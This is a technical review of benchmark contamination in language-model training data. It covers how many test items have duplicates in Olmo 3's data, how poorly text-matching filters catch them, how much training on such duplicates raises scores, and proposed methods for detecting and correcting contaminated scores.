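The team calls its counts lower bounds because the first judge missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training task includes the test task, and 30.4% of such CodeForces pairs. But false alarms matter more than misses when one hit among hundreds of candidates is enough to count a problem as duplicated. On MBPP, the first judge labelled 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one false hit among 100 candidates, though the second judge should have removed many of these. Better evidence comes from each problem's single closest match, which was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP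 problems and 28% of CodeForces problems. With one candidate per problem, false alarms can add only a few points to the MBPP figure.

The other reason for the high counts is the broad definition of a duplicate, which covers any training item that teaches the test item's solution. The team sorted the pairs they had found by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
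| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Training task is more general | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |
| Other, such as a translation | 3.5 | 13.0 |

One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is to find the stretch of a list of integers with the largest sum. If you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, and a standard textbook method solves both. Most people would consider learning that method part of learning to program. MBPP consists of exercises such as picking out the even numbers in a list, so any large body of code will contain all of them under this definition of a duplicate. The 100% figure therefore reflects how elementary MBPP is as much as it reflects anything about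 Olmo 3.

The paraphrases and near-copies are harder to excuse, and standard filters miss most of those too. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published methods on the pairs they had confirmed:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed (%) | MBPP pairs removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (shared strings of 50 characters) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 (shared 13-grams) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 (both phases) | 5.83 | 0.10 |
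| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

This comparison somewhat understates how well all the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already removed the duplicates that their tool caught. Still, in the nine model releases the team surveyed, every method described in any detail works by matching text. Gemini 2.5's developers mention a semantic check but don't explain it.

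The team also trained two classifiers to recognize duplicates, as a first step towards a better filter. On a validation set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the MBPP version found 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. False flags would outnumber real duplicates if duplicates were much rarer in the training data. If 4 in 10,000 training items duplicated a given test problem, the same error rates would flag about 3.6 real duplicates and 71 items that aren't duplicates. The true result would be better because random text is easier to rule out than the near misses in the validation set, but a developer would still want to run an embedding search first and give the classifier only the closest matches.

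### What models learn from the duplicates

The team then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each test and measured its accuracy on both halves. MuSR, which has no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched, contains murder mysteries that a program generated from logic trees. Each has two suspects, so guessing scores 50%. The team made the reworded versions by changing details of the tree that don't affect the solution and generating a new story. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate. The team used a related test as a control to see whether any gain went beyond the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the seen half before the unseen half.

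| Test | Before | After exact copies | After reworded copies | Control test, before → after reworded copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The model gained over 20 points on both seen and unseen MuSR mysteries, whether it trained on exact or reworded copies. Training on the existing items most similar to MuSR barely changed the score. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

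The equal gain on unseen items weakens the case that duplicates are the problem. The training data contains no duplicates of the unseen mysteries, only other mysteries from the same program. The model has practised the test's type of question, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. A developer could get much the same gain by generating new mysteries, without using any test items.

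The other two tests don't show the pattern clearly. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on a version that combined shuffled clues, new categories and new wording lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The released Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. On MBPP, training on reworded solutions raised accuracy on unseen problems by about seven points, though each score had a standard error of 3.4 points. It also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by almost 12 points, and this transfer goes against the team's general conclusion.

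HumanEval was also the only good control. Olmo 3 scores 28% on MuSR's control test, True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that scores so close to chance may not show an improvement even if its reasoning has got better. ZebraLogic's control was ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions rather than logic puzzles. The team acknowledges both weaknesses and recommends that other researchers choose a control on which the model scores well above chance.

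### A realistic dose

Training on nothing but duplicates exaggerates their effect, so the team also estimated how common they are. Of the 0.1% of training items most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates. If we ignore the rest of the data, that comes to 0.001 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. They then trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. These are the scores on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes:

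| Base model | No duplicates | Reworded duplicates | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The gains from reworded duplicates are 10 to 11 points and statistically significant for all three models. For Olmo 3, the size of the gain depends on when in training it is measured. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% and the contaminated one 56.5%. The clean model's score then fell, which accounts for over half of the final gap.

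Calling the rate "realistic" is also generous. It comes from MBPP, whose exercises are among the most common programming problems, while the search of Olmo 3's data found no MuSR duplicates. At 4 in 10,000 for each of 125 mysteries, 5% of the training data would be murder mysteries in one format. Few developers would have that much material for a single test unless they were aiming at it. On the other hand, the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and closed models may be trained on far more synthetic text, much of it made by rewording existing problems. The experiment shows that a modest amount of training on similar items can raise a score by ten points, but not how much of any released model's score came from such training.

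### Detecting contamination from the finished model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so auditors want to detect contamination from the model alone. Most methods look for signs of memorization, such as an unusually high probability for the text of a test item. A common measure of their success is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen training item a higher score than a randomly chosen new item. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

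Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested this on models that write long chains of thought. They trained four such models on half of the questions from each of six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives average accuracy over the six tests.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
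| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8 | 69.2 |

They then tried ten detection methods, and almost all performed about as well as guessing. Consistent with the MuSR result, the models' confidence had risen by a similar amount on the questions they trained on and on the other half of the test, which left little difference to detect. Auditors also don't have the worked solutions that the model trained on, which makes memorized text harder to recognize. In a separate experiment with ordinary chat models, several methods worked at first, but later reinforcement learning weakened the signal while much of the accuracy gain remained.

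Detection works better when the same text appears many times in the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used two 8-billion-parameter Hubble models. They had the same training, except that one also received test questions, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. Simple detectors were barely better than chance for questions inserted once and almost perfect for those inserted 64 times or more. A positive result from a good detector can therefore be strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result is little evidence against it, especially for a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release intermediate training checkpoints so that outsiders can see when a score jumped.

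### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei and colleagues propose estimating what a model would have scored without the leak. The developer deliberately adds a few test items to the training data and keeps a record of them, which the researchers call spiking. Because the developer knows which items the model has seen and which it hasn't, they can be used to calibrate a detector, so that its output becomes a probability. The corrected score is

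$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly and 0 if not, $m_i$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the item leaked, and $c_i$ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. The estimate of $c_i$ is based on another language model's performance on the item. Suppose the model answers an item correctly, with $m_i = 0.9$ and $c_i = 0.4$. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

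The researchers tested this on simulated versions of MMLU in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and took the true score from the clean Hubble model. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. The middle method uses only the detector and gives less weight to items that probably leaked.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Less weight on leaked items | Full formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
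| Random, 1 copy each | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Only easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Only hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The formula removes most of the error when many questions leak at random. If only easy questions leak, it makes the corrected score substantially too low, because the model would have answered those questions correctly anyway. Developers rarely know which case applies, but widely copied questions might well be easier than average, as the matched MMLU questions in OLMo 2's data may have been.

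Only ten spiked examples were enough to calibrate the detector, and a detector calibrated on Wikipedia passages worked about as well on test questions as one calibrated on the test itself. The second model needs several hundred clean items. The main obstacle is that the developer has to cooperate, and a developer honest enough to spike the training data would probably also be willing to search it for test items.

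The method covers only exact copies, and extending it to reworded ones would also require deciding which gains to correct for. Wei and colleagues assume that if leaked questions make a model better at other questions in the test, the improvement is generalization and needs no correction. Spiesberger and colleagues count the same improvement as inflation. On MuSR, Wei's view would leave the gain on the unseen half in the score, while Spiesberger's would subtract all of it. Either view can be right, depending on what the score is meant to measure. The gain is real if the score is meant to show users how well a model solves MuSR mysteries, but most of it should probably be subtracted if the score is meant to measure reasoning.

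### Tests that resist training

It would be simpler to keep the questions out of training data in the first place, as private tests do. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study in which models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on an unpublished imitation of GSM8K than on the original. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes or verify the results. Tests with new questions every round take continual work, and their scores are hard to compare.

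Their own proposal is to publish the numbers a model stores while reading a question, instead of the question itself, which would keep the test fixed and public. Evaluators would use plain-text sample questions to work out how to convert one reference model's numbers into numbers the model under test can use.

The conversion is a weak point. The argument for it relies on findings that different networks learn similar representations and that researchers can join parts of two networks with a simple layer. A small loss in conversion might not matter for those purposes, but in a benchmark it would lower scores, especially for the models that differ most from the reference model, so a ranking would partly measure similarity to the reference.

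Secrecy is a bigger problem. If a model can answer a question from the stored numbers, someone can probably recover the plain text by asking it to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues require only that recovering the text be impractical at scale, which would still stop web crawlers from picking it up by accident. A password-protected archive already gives roughly the same protection and is much simpler.

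Hiding the questions also doesn't stop models from training on similar items that other people write independently. MBPP's exercises would be common on the web even if nobody had published MBPP, and a developer who knows the format of a hidden test can still generate practice questions for it.
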